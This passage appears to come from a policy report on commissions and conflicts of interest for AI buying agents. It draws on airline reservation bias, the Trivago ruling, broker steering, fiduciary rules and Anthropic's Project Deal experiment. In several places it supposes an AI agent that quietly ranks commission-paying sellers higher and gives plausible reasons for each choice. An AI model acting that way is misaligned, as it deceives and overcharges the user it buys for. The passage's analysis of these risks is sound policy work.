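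The same model assumes a neutral agent, but in it a platform has a reason to abandon that neutrality. When the platform hosts the premium and budget products, an honest agent always benefits buyers overall and always reduces the platform's profit, partly because some buyers switch to the standard product, on which the platform earns nothing. With a different mix of hosted products, an honest agent can benefit both buyers and the platform, but only if the quality range is wide and the product the platform doesn't host is good enough to help buyers without taking too much business from the premium one. When those conditions don't hold, a platform that also runs the agent could earn more by leaving that product off the list.

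## What happened when comparison sites were paid by sellers?

Computers have ranked offers for buyers since the 1970s, and sellers have usually paid for the service. Airlines built the first large systems and used them to put their own flights at the top of travel agents' screens. Comparison websites later charged sellers for clicks or sales. Regulators and courts have examined both kinds of system and measured some of the effects that models of commissions predict.

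### How airlines biased the travel agent's screen

In the mid-1970s, US airlines discussed building a joint reservation system for travel agencies. The plan collapsed when United and American, the two largest domestic airlines, withdrew to build their own systems, according to *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990), which grew out of an antitrust suit against them. United built Apollo and American built Sabre. Travel agents could use either system to look up fares, times and free seats, book flights and print tickets. Both systems also listed rival airlines, because no airline flew everywhere and few travel agents had more than one system. By the time of the Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a federal appeals ruling on the first rules against bias in these systems, agencies with 43% of the industry's revenue used Sabre and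 agencies with 27% used Apollo.

The court explained the bias with an invented example. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at about noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at 12:00, and United has an identical one at 12:25. Apollo adds a 30-minute "penalty" to Frontier's flight, so it ranks as if it left at 12:30 and appears below United's. The true times are still shown, so an attentive travel agent can see which flight is closer to noon, but many passengers do not care about 25 minutes. Each screen also held only eight flights, so a penalty could push a more convenient flight onto the next screen, which the travel agent might never open. Regulators now call this kind of ranking self-preferencing, and it was also the issue in the European Union's case over Google Shopping.

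Measuring the effect was difficult because the flight at the top of a fair list is often the one that suits the passenger best. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) attributes the first flight's extra bookings partly to its suitability and partly to its position. An analysis prepared for United in 1983 concluded that the airline's revenue rose by 13% when a travel agency installed Apollo instead of another airline's system, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. United later argued that about half of this increase was business it would otherwise have lost to the other system's owner.

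GAO accepted that owning a system brought in extra revenue but found the evidence too weak to say how much. The 13% also covers more than the order of flights on a screen. A Department of Transportation study (1988) discussed a "halo effect", the extra passenger revenue an airline receives because of its relationship with the travel agents who use its system.

### What the 1984 rules required and how owners adapted

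The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, concluded that neither travel agencies nor their customers could prevent the bias or make up for it. Its rules, which took effect in November 1984, barred airline-owned systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights and required them to charge every airline the same booking fees. United and American responded by setting uniform fees that raised the total other airlines paid, although some paid less than before. The airlines that paid more complained that the systems' owners were still abusing their power.

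The owners also found new ways to favour their own flights. The rules covered only each system's main display, so some systems offered biased secondary displays until the Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, persuaded them to stop. Other systems chose ranking criteria that didn't mention any airline but favoured their owner's routes.

Apollo, for example, ranked flights largely by how close their departure was to the time the customer had asked for. This often placed an inconvenient connection above a flight without a change of plane. United and US Airways, Apollo's main American owners, ran large hubs and sold many connections. Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express, which did not, complained about the ranking, as did the main association of travel agents.

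Frontier had a similar complaint about Denver, where United had its hub. Apollo ranked connections on a single airline higher, and it treated a commuter airline flying under United's code as United. It therefore ranked a connection from the commuter airline's turboprop to a United flight above one from a Frontier jet to the same United flight.

Rules against this were hard to write because the criteria had some merit. Travellers generally preferred to stay with one airline, and the dispute was about how much weight that preference deserved. The Department of Transportation had earlier declined to make each system prove that its criteria met consumers' wishes, partly because officials would have had to second-guess ranking decisions. Internal documents sometimes revealed an airline's motives. American, for example, asked for limits on other systems' use of total travel time as a ranking factor,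 and its own documents showed that this factor tended to lower its flights in the list.

In 1997 the Department required every system to offer at least one display without the single-airline preference, and every display either to use total travel time as a significant factor or to rank single-plane flights above connections. Even a fair list did not remove every advantage of owning a system. GAO noted in a late-1980s review that technical links between a system and its owner's internal computers could make the owner's flights easier and more reliable to book.

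### Why the rules ended

By 2004, every US airline with a controlling stake in a reservation system had sold it, and airlines were selling more tickets on their own websites. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) let most of the rules expire in January of that year and ended the ban on biased displays on July 31. The department kept the ban for those six months because it thought the systems might well bias their displays if the ban ended immediately. Now that the airlines had sold their stakes, the remaining danger was that a system would sell airlines better positions in its displays.

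According to Consumer Reports' *Internet Travel Industry* (2013), tests that began in 2000 had already found "disturbing evidence of bias" in how travel websites presented fares. Twelve years after the old ban ended, the Department of Transportation's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) introduced a new ban on bias in flight search results shown by airlines and ticket agents. The new ban was narrower in one respect, because it prohibited only undisclosed bias.

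### How Trivago chose its top offer

Trivago compares prices for the same hotel on different booking sites. From 2016 to 2017 it advertised "your ideal hotel for the best price" on Australian television. For each hotel, its website showed one offer in large green type, three others in smaller type beside it, and the rest behind a button marked "More Deals". Booking sites paid Trivago for each click on their offer, whether or not the person booked. Each site bid an amount per click, and Trivago hid any offer whose bid fell below a minimum.

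The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020), Justice Moshinsky described an algorithm that scored each offer mainly on its price and the booking site's payment per click, which Trivago adjusted with a multiplier. The offer with the highest score took the top position. Two computer scientists analysed data from three dates and four Australian cities and agreed on how the top offer compared with the cheapest.

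| Price of the top offer | Share of hotel listings |
|---|---|
| Same as the cheapest offer | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% higher | 29.9% |
| More than 1% and up to 5% higher | 16.2% |
| More than 5% and up to 10% higher | 9.4% |
| More than 10% higher | 11.3% |

On Trivago, the top offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings, though the price difference was often trivial. This figure takes into account cheaper offers that Trivago had left off the page because the booking site had bid too little. In 95.9% of the cases where the top offer was not the cheapest, its booking site had bid more than the cheapest offer's site.

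The experts disagreed about how much the payments mattered in general. Mr Bajanov, for the ACCC, examined which offers had won and calculated that payment per click had a relative importance of 53% to 59%, compared with about 1% for price. Professor Parkes, for Trivago, changed the prices and payments fed into the algorithm and observed which offers then won. This method gave price a relative importance of 46% to 60% and payment 34% to 45%.

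Parkes explained the difference with apartments in his neighbourhood. They all rent for about the same amount, so natural light may seem to matter more than price to a tenant choosing one. But an apartment priced well above the others would get no visitors. Similarly, booking sites had to match each other's prices to have a chance of the top position, and payment then often determined which of them got it. The judge considered both methods valid for different questions and saw no need to choose between them. Even by Parkes's method, payment was a very significant factor.

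Trivago also argued that a high bid could be a sign of a better offer. A booking site can afford to pay more per click if its visitors often go on to book, and they may book because the offer includes breakfast or free cancellation. Parkes collected three samples of 27 to 30 listings in which the top offer cost over 1% more than the cheapest one displayed, and found that the top offer tended to have better features. The judge was not persuaded, because the algorithm did not take such features into account, neither expert knew how booking sites set their bids, and Parkes had not estimated what the extras were worth.

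### What the ranking cost travellers

Most people clicked the offer that Trivago highlighted. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022) records about 111 million clicks on booking sites' offers between December 2016 and September 2019, of which 93% were on the top offer. About 57 million clicks were on a top offer that was not the cheapest.

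Only about 3% of clicks led to a booking. Trivago and the ACCC estimated that travellers who booked a top offer that wasn't the cheapest paid A$37 million more in total than the cheapest offers would have cost. The judge reduced this to about A$30 million to allow for cancellations. Before that reduction, the difference was a little over A$20 a booking, which few travellers would notice. Trivago had no data on what each offer included, so some of the extra money may have paid for a better room or more flexible terms.

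Trivago earned A$53 million to A$58 million more from those clicks than it would have from clicks on the cheapest offers, or roughly A$1 more per click. As in the coffee-machine example, Trivago gained more than the buyers lost. Yet its Australian business made only about A$6.7 million in profit from 2017 to 2019, because it spent about three-quarters of its revenue on advertising to attract more travellers.

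In *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Trivago's appeal against the finding that it had misled consumers. The judge later ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million. Trivago had proposed at most A$15 million and the ACCC at least A$90 million. The penalty was several times Trivago's Australian profit but less than the extra revenue it earned from clicks on more expensive offers. The court also barred Trivago for five years from presenting its top offers as the cheapest or most attractive when they were not. Trivago could still rank offers by payment if it stopped misdescribing the results.

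The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took a similar approach to LendEDU, a comparison site for student loans and other financial products. It alleged that LendEDU sold higher rankings and ratings while telling readers that payments from advertisers did not affect its information. According to MediaPost's *LendEDU Duped Consumers With Fake Reviews, Paid Ratings*, the FTC alleged that LendEDU asked one company to raise its payment to $16 a click to keep the top spot. The agency also found that LendEDU's employees, their relatives and other associates had written 90% of the 126 Trustpilot reviews of the site.

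LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 in a settlement that the FTC's commissioners accepted 5–0 in February 2020. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, as Garrett reported in *Lender Ranking Website Accused By FTC Of Misleading Rankings* (2020). The order, which Mondaq summarises, requires LendEDU to disclose clearly when payment influences its rankings, but does not ban such payment.

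### Where comparison sites helped buyers

Comparison sites paid by sellers have also served many buyers well. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent a year examining them in markets such as insurance, energy, broadband, flights and credit cards. Its report, *Digital comparison tools* (2017), concludes that they save people time and make suppliers compete harder. For many suppliers, the commission was lower than the cost of attracting a new customer directly. This matters for models such as Ronayne's, in which commissions push prices up, because a supplier that sells without a comparison site still has to pay for advertising.

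The sites worked best in car insurance. Their ranking rule probably helped, because insurance, flight and energy sites usually listed the cheapest offer or the largest saving first, and users can easily check an order based on price. Two-thirds of hotel sites listed "recommended" results first, an order that is much harder to check. The CMA's *Digital comparison tools market study* (2017) found that people seldom re-sorted a list that began with the lowest price. In a survey, 41% of recent users had not re-sorted or filtered their results on any kind of site, so they saw only the default order.

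Comparison results also helped people bargain with suppliers. Among recent users who bought elsewhere, 44% had used the results to negotiate a better deal. An insurer that offered a long-standing customer a high renewal price could lose that customer to a rival quoted on a comparison site, even if the site earned nothing from the sale.

People can protect themselves from a biased site by checking another, but fewer do so than surveys suggest. In the CMA's survey, 64% of recent users said they had used more than one site on their last search. The CMA then matched insurance quotes from the four largest sites by postcode and date of birth. Only 29% of people seeking car insurance, and 11% of those seeking home insurance, had got quotes from more than one of the four in a month. Survey respondents may have counted sites they visited without requesting a quote, and the matching could miss someone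 who used two sites in different months. Insurance quotes also require long forms, so people may compare more sites when they buy broadband or flights.

Interviews for the study suggested that users generally did not know how comparison sites earned money. Those who learned about commissions tended to think they were high, but their trust in the sites hardly changed. Some cared more about getting a good deal, and others saw the same price on the supplier's own website and assumed the commission cost them nothing.

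Hotel booking sites were more troublesome, and the CMA took separate action against them. In 2019 six sites, including Booking.com, Expedia and Trivago, formally agreed to tell people when a hotel's commission had affected its position in the results.

### Price-parity clauses and rankings that punish discounts

An insurer sells a policy for £300 on a comparison site that takes a £50 commission. A new site charges only £30, so the insurer could sell the policy there for £280 and still keep £250. But a wide price-parity clause in its contract with the first site forbids it from offering a lower price on a rival site. The new site therefore cannot turn its lower commission into lower prices for buyers, and the first site can raise its commission without becoming the more expensive place to buy. A narrow clause forbids the insurer only from charging less on its own website than on the comparison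 site.

In Edelman and Wright's model, these clauses make prices uniform, which leads to excessive use of intermediaries. The CMA had "strong concerns" about the wide version and investigated Compare the Market's contracts with home insurers. It fined the site in 2020, but the Competition Appeal Tribunal overturned the decision in 2022 because the CMA had not proved that the clauses harmed competition. Several European countries narrowed or banned parity clauses in the hotel trade from 2015 onwards. A group of competition authorities surveyed the results and found that more hotels began to charge different prices on different booking sites, while commission rates changed little.

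A booking site can also discourage discounts through its ranking. Matthias Hunold, Reinhold Kesler and Ulrich Laitenberger found that hotels tended to appear lower in booking sites' results when they charged less on other sites or on their own. This would pressure hotels to keep prices uniform even without a contract clause requiring it. The sites may not intend to punish discounts, though. People who find a room cheaper elsewhere book it there, so a site that ranks hotels by expected bookings will move that hotel down. Either way, travellers who rely on the ranking are less likely to see hotels that are cheaper elsewhere.

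Edelman, in *Impact of OTA Bias and Consolidation on Consumers*, argues that such reordering gives booking sites more power over hotels and so raises the fees hotels pay. He doubts that travellers will stop it by changing their display settings or complaining. Other researchers are more positive about rankings. Ursu, who used data from a ranking experiment at Expedia, describes how ordered lists make searching easier and help people find a suitable product. In preliminary work with data from Expedia's website, Eisfeld found that a hotel that lowered its price there got a better position. A booking site can thus reward a hotel for cutting its price on the site and still favour hotels that don't offer lower prices elsewhere.

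### From a ranked list to a delegated purchase

An AI agent that buys for a person also has to rank offers, so its builder could use many of the methods in these cases. The builder could give sellers that pay no commission a small ranking penalty, as Apollo could with Frontier's flights, or let payment decide between offers at nearly the same price. The builder could also choose a reasonable-sounding criterion that happens to favour paying sellers, as OpenAI did when it made Instant Checkout a ranking factor.

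Trivago users could see other offers and click "More Deals", whereas an agent's approval screen may show only the chosen item. Seeing other offers protected most travellers less than it might seem, since 93% of clicks went to the top offer. Visible listings were more useful to airlines. Alaska, Midwest Express and Frontier could see where their flights appeared on Apollo's screens and take examples to the regulator. A shop that a buyer's agent passes over may never learn that the agent considered it, so the sellers with the strongest reason to complain would have less evidence. Builders could restore some of this visibility by keeping a list of rejected offers and their prices for the buyer.

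Few people seek insurance quotes from a second comparison site, probably in part because they would have to fill in the same long form again. An agent could fill in the forms on all four large British sites and check the insurers' own websites too, so a biased ranking on any one site would matter less. This would work only if the sites allowed the agent to use them and its builder let it search sites that pay the builder nothing.

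## What have the rules for human brokers achieved?

Human brokers posed the same problem long before comparison sites existed, because sellers often pay the person who advises the buyer. Lawmakers and courts have tried four main remedies: making brokers disclose conflicts of interest, legally requiring them to act in the client's interest (a duty of loyalty), banning commissions, and giving each side of a deal its own representative. Most of the evidence on how well these remedies work comes from housing and finance.

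### How American home buyers got brokers of their own

A home sale in the United States usually involves two brokers, whom most Americans call agents. One lists the home for the seller and the other shows homes to the buyer. For much of the twentieth century, both legally worked for the seller. Brokers shared their listings through a local database, the Multiple Listing Service, and anyone who brought a buyer to a listed home became a subagent of the seller's broker. If a buyer offered $190,000 and mentioned being able to pay $200,000, the broker showing them the home had a duty to tell the seller. In a survey for a 1983 Federal Trade Commission report, about seven in ten buyers believed that the broker who showed them homes represented them.

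In 1993 the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the industry's main trade association, stopped requiring its members to offer subagency with each listing, and it became common for buyers to have a broker who owed them loyalty. Some states also began requiring a written agreement between buyers and their brokers. *Commissions and Omissions* (Banerjee and Paciorek, 2025), a Federal Reserve research note, identifies 15 such states, from Minnesota in 1993 to Maryland in 2016.

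The buyer's broker now worked for the buyer, but the seller still paid the broker's commission. The seller agreed on a total commission with the listing broker, typically 5% or 6% of the price, and the listing broker offered about half of it to whoever brought the buyer. Brokers could see this offer in the database, but buyers could not.

### Why a duty of loyalty did not settle the seller's side

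The seller's broker had always owed loyalty to the seller. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson tested how well that duty worked by comparing about 3,300 homes that brokers in suburban Chicago sold for themselves with more than 90,000 that they sold for clients. The brokers' own homes sold for 3.7% more than similar homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Han and Hong (2020) cite this as evidence that brokers' goals differ from their clients'.

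Suppose that waiting another ten days would add $10,000 to a home's price. With a 5% commission, the seller would keep $9,500 of that. The listing firm would receive $250 and, under a common split, pass $150 to the individual broker, who would have to hold more viewings to earn it. So the broker has a reason to recommend accepting a lower offer now, even though no rival buyer or seller is paying for that advice.

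Levitt and Syverson found a larger gap on streets with varied houses, where owners had less to compare their home with, and a smaller one in later years, as the internet made prices easier to look up. Both patterns suggest that brokers were taking advantage of what their clients didn't know, though part of the gap could also exist because brokers own better homes or are more patient sellers.

### Homes that paid the buyer's broker less

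Commission offers varied from home to home, which gave the buyer's broker a reason to steer clients toward homes that offered more. On a $500,000 home, an offer of 2.5% was worth $12,500 to the broker's firm and an offer of 2% was worth $10,000. *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2017) studied 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Of these, 59% offered 2.5% and 31% offered 2%. Homes that offered less than 2.5% were 5 percentage points less likely to sell. Those that did sell took 12% longer but went for about the same price.

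These homes could have been less attractive, or had patient owners or lazy listing brokers. Barwick and colleagues therefore compared repeat listings of the same home and repeat sales by the same owner. They also compared pairs of homes that the same broker had listed in the same year for nearly the same pay, but with different commissions offered to the buyer's broker. The disadvantage persisted in each comparison. It was larger where many neighbouring homes offered high commissions, which made it easy for a broker to show the buyer something else.

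Barwick and colleagues inferred steering from sales without observing which homes brokers showed to buyers, so they could not estimate how many buyers missed a better home.

Steering also made it harder for brokers to compete by charging less. A seller who cut the commission offered to the buyer's broker from 2.5% to 2% on a $479,000 home could save about $2,400, but another six months of owning the home would cost about $12,700. A low offer made only a few more sellers in a hundred wait that long, but a cautious seller might still have paid the usual rate. Low-commission listings from new firms outside the big chains were a further 2 percentage points less likely to sell.

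### The 2024 Realtors settlement

In October 2023 a Missouri jury found that the National Association of Realtors (NAR) and several large brokerages had conspired to keep commissions high, and awarded home sellers about $1.8 billion. NAR settled in March 2024 for $418 million and changed its rules that August. The databases where brokers share listings can no longer carry offers of payment to buyers' brokers. Before touring homes with a broker, a buyer must sign an agreement that states the broker's pay, and the broker may not accept more than that amount from anyone. Sellers can still choose to pay the buyer's broker.

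The cap on pay removes one reason to steer. If the buyer has agreed to 2.5%, the broker earns no more from a home whose seller offers 3%. But when a seller offers nothing, the buyer has to pay the fee directly, so a broker who doubts the buyer can afford it still has a reason to avoid that home.

Early figures on commissions conflicted. Axios' *Why broker fees have barely changed since the big settlement* (2025) cites research by the trade publication RISMedia in which average total commissions fell from 5.64% to 4.96% in the months after the change. Later figures show no lasting fall. Redfin's *The Average Buyer’s Agent Commission has Risen Slightly Since New NAR Rules* (2025) puts the average commission for buyers' brokers at 2.36% in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.42% a year later, an increase of $240 on a $400,000 home. Redfin is a brokerage and used sales connected with its own business,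 but another company's survey also found a rise, with total commissions up 0.12 percentage points in a year to 5.44% in 2025, according to National Mortgage News' *Commission cuts stall as sellers stick to old ways*.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Escalating Housing Costs, Hidden Listings* (2026) concludes that commissions had still not fallen significantly. In December, Ostrowski (2026) wrote in *A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money* that the promised savings had not arrived.

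One reason is that the new rules rely on people to bargain, and most don't. In a July 2026 survey of 500 recent sellers (Dickerson, 2026, *Only 1 in 3 sellers are negotiating agent commissions*), 59% did not know they could decline to pay the buyer's broker. Only 33% of those who had used a broker asked for a lower commission, although many brokers agree when asked. National Mortgage News adds that many sellers' brokers still recommend offering to pay the buyer's broker.

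Earlier state rules requiring written buyer agreements also gave little reason to expect a large change. Banerjee and Paciorek analysed about 45 million listings from 1995 to 2023 and found that these rules had no statistically significant effect on commissions. But sellers then still advertised what they would pay buyers' agents, so buyers who signed an agreement seldom had to pay the fee themselves.

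A stricter rule that required buyers and sellers each to pay their own broker might do more. Kim (2025) models such a rule in *The Equilibrium Impacts of Broker Incentives in the Real Estate Market*. According to Banerjee and Paciorek's summary, commissions in the model fall by at least half and house prices also fall. In *NAR Settlement, House Prices, and Consumer Welfare*, however, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2024) present a model in which lower commissions tend to raise prices, because a home is worth more when it will cost less to resell. Most of the gains therefore go to people who already own homes.

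The settlement may have had other drawbacks. RISMedia (2025) reports that Jefferson Duarte and David Zhang of Rice University found that more buyers were going without a broker. These buyers may overpay, but they may also keep some of the money a broker would have earned, and the researchers call the net effect ambiguous. The Consumer Federation of America also warns about the growth of "pocket listings", which brokers show only to selected buyers and colleagues.

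The settlement's rules are likely to last, since a federal appeals court upheld it in August 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga*). The commission figures do not show whether the settlement has reduced steering, because brokers could charge as much as before and still show homes more fairly. Finding out would require a new study like the one in Massachusetts.

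### What financial advisers told undercover clients

Financial advisers often earn more from some investments than from others. *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) tested how this affects their advice by sending trained people, posing as clients, on nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Each visitor described one of four portfolios: investments that had recently done well, a large holding of their employer's shares, a low-cost and well-diversified index fund, or cash.

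The portfolios helped the researchers distinguish advisers' mistakes from self-interest. Chasing recent high performers is usually a bad strategy, but the trades earn advisers money. A low-fee index fund serves most clients well but earns an adviser little. The advisers tended to encourage clients who chased high performers, and they urged even clients who held the index fund to move into higher-fee, actively managed funds.

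The visits covered one metropolitan area and ended before anyone invested money. The advisers may also have believed what they said. Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero later found that Canadian advisers chased returns and bought expensive active funds with their own savings too. Banning commissions or imposing a duty of loyalty would do little to correct advisers who believe their own bad advice.

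### A legal duty to put the client first

For years, US stockbrokers had to recommend only "suitable" investments, a standard that ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018) calls vague. A fiduciary duty is stricter because it requires the adviser to put the client's interest first. Two studies measured its effect on sales of annuities, insurance contracts meant to provide income in retirement.

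Brokers owe a fiduciary duty in some states but not in others. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) used this difference to study sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out some time after purchase. The duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points. On a $100,000 investment that would otherwise earn 4% a year, an increase of that size adds about $3,600 over ten years.

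The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms into the market by 16%. If it did this only by adding paperwork and other fixed costs, it could drive out good firms as well as bad ones. Bhattacharya and colleagues used a model to separate the effect of fixed costs from that of making bad advice more costly, such as through a greater risk of lawsuits, and found that both mattered. In simulations for the version published in 2025, each further tightening of the duty improved advice. But the study covers only one type of product, and the states may differ in other ways that affect sales.

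*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2020) examines variable annuities, whose value depends on how investments perform. It estimates that sales responded about four times as strongly to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. In April 2015 the Department of Labor proposed a fiduciary duty for brokers who advise on retirement accounts. Over the following year, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%. Sales of all variable annuities fell by 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion a quarter, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*.

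Insurers also began to offer relatively more low-expense products. The industry was responding to a proposed rule, which the department did not finalize until April 2016 and a federal appeals court struck down in 2018. The insurance analyst Moore (2020) disputed the research in *Flawed Study Captures the Variable Annuity Industry’s Attention*. Comparing sales before and after the proposal also cannot rule out other causes or show what savers bought instead. Egan and colleagues used a model to estimate the overall effect and concluded that investors gained.

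### Britain's ban on commissions

At the end of 2012, Britain banned companies that provide investment products from paying commission to financial advisers on new sales. Under this reform, the Retail Distribution Review, clients agree a fee with their adviser and pay it directly or out of their investment. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), also raised the qualifications that advisers need.

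The ban appears to have changed what advisers recommended. An FCA review found that commission was no longer a driving factor in their recommendations, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA*. FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) concludes that companies whose products had paid little or no commission could now compete on more equal terms. It also finds that advisers' charges had probably risen for at least some clients. Britain introduced the ban and the new qualifications together and nationwide, so the reviews had no similar group of unaffected advisers for comparison.

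Critics feared that people with small savings would lose access to advice. Suppose advising any client costs £900. At a 3% commission, a client investing £10,000 brings in £300 and a client investing £100,000 brings in £3,000, so the wealthier client subsidises the poorer one. After a ban on commission, each might pay £900, which is 9% of the smaller investment but less than 1% of the larger one. The client with £10,000 may reasonably decide to do without advice.

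The evidence on access is mixed. Investment Week reported that the FCA saw "little evidence" that advice had become much less available, although some clients decided advice wasn't worth the price once they could see what they were paying. About 6% of British adults received financial advice in 2017 and about 8% by the time of a later FCA evaluation, according to Financial Reporter's *Progress in adviser market moving at a 'glacial pace' following FCA reviews*. These figures begin five years after the ban, so they don't show how many people stopped taking advice when the ban came in. New pension rules in 2015 also gave people more choice over their retirement savings, which probably increased demand for advice.

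### Stockbrokers who take payment but owe the best price

US regulators took a different approach to stockbrokers. Many brokers send customers' orders to trading firms that pay the broker for them, a practice known as payment for order flow. The broker may keep the payment but must take reasonable care to get the customer the best available terms, a duty known as "best execution".

Suppose the best publicly quoted price for a share is $10.00 and a trading firm can profitably sell it to a customer for $9.99. The firm could give the customer the whole cent as a better price, or pay part of it to the broker. According to a 2020 Securities and Exchange Commission order against Robinhood, a trading app that charged no commission, trading firms said that other large brokers typically got customers four times as much in better prices as they took in payments. Robinhood negotiated roughly the reverse.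 The Commission found that this cost customers $34.1 million, even after counting what they saved on commissions. Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

Robinhood may not be typical. Christopher Schwarz and colleagues placed about 85,000 trades through six accounts at five brokers, sending identical orders at the same time. The average cost of buying and then selling a share ranged from 0.07% to 0.46% of its value. Differences in payment for order flow did not explain the gap, so a broker that refuses such payments does not necessarily get better prices. The experiment also shows that the duty of best execution allows large differences between brokers, and that few customers could discover them alone.

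A best-execution duty is easier to enforce for shares than it would be for shopping. Identical shares trade at public prices, so a regulator can check what the customer should have paid when the trade was made. An AI agent that buys a coffee machine has to weigh delivery, warranty and the shop's reliability, and its builder could cite any of these to defend a more expensive choice.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

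Disclosure is the most common of the four remedies. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. It is cheap, and it leaves people free to use a conflicted adviser. It works only if clients know how far to discount the advice and disclosing the conflict doesn't change what advisers say.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both conditions with jars of coins. One group of volunteers estimated how much money each jar held and earned more for accurate estimates. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, but each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when the estimate was high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict.

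Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The average estimates in the three groups were roughly $14, $17 and $18. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the advisers' exaggeration, and they earned less than those who didn't know.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. The advisers may have expected the estimators to discount their advice and raised it to compensate, or they may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the estimators had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up experiments on both explanations.

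Unlike most real clients, the estimators had no way to punish a bad adviser. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In other experiments, advisers could refuse the conflict of interest, and many did when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Disclosure can therefore work by changing which payments an adviser accepts, even if clients make poor use of the information.

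Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of the experiments that support disclosure overstate how well it works, because participants can tell that the adviser is deliberately lying. A doctor who prefers a sponsor's drug may sincerely think it is better, so patients have little reason to suspect a lie. An AI agent's user is in a similar position if the agent gives a plausible reason for every choice. A notice that the agent's builder earns commissions would not show which choices the commissions had changed, or by how much.

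### Which remedies changed behaviour

The best evidence that rules change what advisers sell comes from fiduciary duties and Britain's commission ban. But the fiduciary duty also discouraged firms from entering the market, and the British reforms probably raised fees for some clients. The annuity studies measured the benefits of the duty more precisely than the FCA's reviews measured those of the ban.

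Separate representation gave home buyers a broker who no longer had to pass their secrets to the seller, but brokers still steered buyers while commission offers varied from home to home. The 2024 settlement addressed those offers more directly, but it has not lowered commissions much. Disclosure has worked least well when clients can only discount the advice, and better when it leads advisers to turn down the payment.

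Some of these costs might be lower for AI agents. Britain's ban on commissions threatened access to advice because an adviser's time costs about as much for a small client as for a large one. Running an AI agent for one more purchase costs far less, so a similar ban need not price out people who spend little. But the builder of an agent that is free to use would still need another source of income. Courts and regulators could enforce the proposed duty of loyalty on AI builders only if someone could detect when an agent had broken it.

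## What happens when buyers' agents deal with sellers' agents?

A buyer can overpay even when their AI agent is perfectly loyal. One cause is a capability gap, where the seller's agent bargains better than the buyer's. Another is presentation, where the buyer's agent picks a worse offer because it is at the top of the page or the seller has worded it well. Since 2025, researchers have measured both kinds of loss, mostly in simulated markets and once with real goods. For everyday shopping, presentation probably costs buyers more at present, because most online shops have fixed prices. Bargaining matters more for cars, rented homes, building work and second-hand goods.

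### An office market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 of the company's San Francisco employees traded their belongings through AI agents. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees, who afterwards brought in the goods and exchanged them.

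The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. They bargained entirely in ordinary language, with no set procedure. Some results were odd, such as when one agent bought a snowboard identical to one already owned by the person it was buying for. But most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in parallel, only for research. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants exchanged real goods based on the deals in one of the all-Opus markets, but they didn't know which market counted until they had completed a survey about all four. Because the same people offered the same things in each market,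 Anthropic could compare what an item sold for with a stronger or weaker agent.

### One bike, two prices

In a market where every agent ran on Opus, a buyer's agent announced that its principal wanted any kind of bike and could spend up to $100. A seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs, for about $75. The buyer's agent brought up the tyres and the latch and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they settled on $65.

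The price was the midpoint of the two opening figures. If the buyer's agent had opened at $35, the midpoint would have been $55. The buyer's agent had also revealed its whole budget before the seller named a price, which an experienced human bargainer would avoid.

When a weaker agent, Haiku, represented the seller, the same buyer paid $38 for the same bike, $27 less than when the seller had a stronger agent. Two negotiations can differ by chance, so the averages across many items are better evidence.

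### What the stronger model was worth

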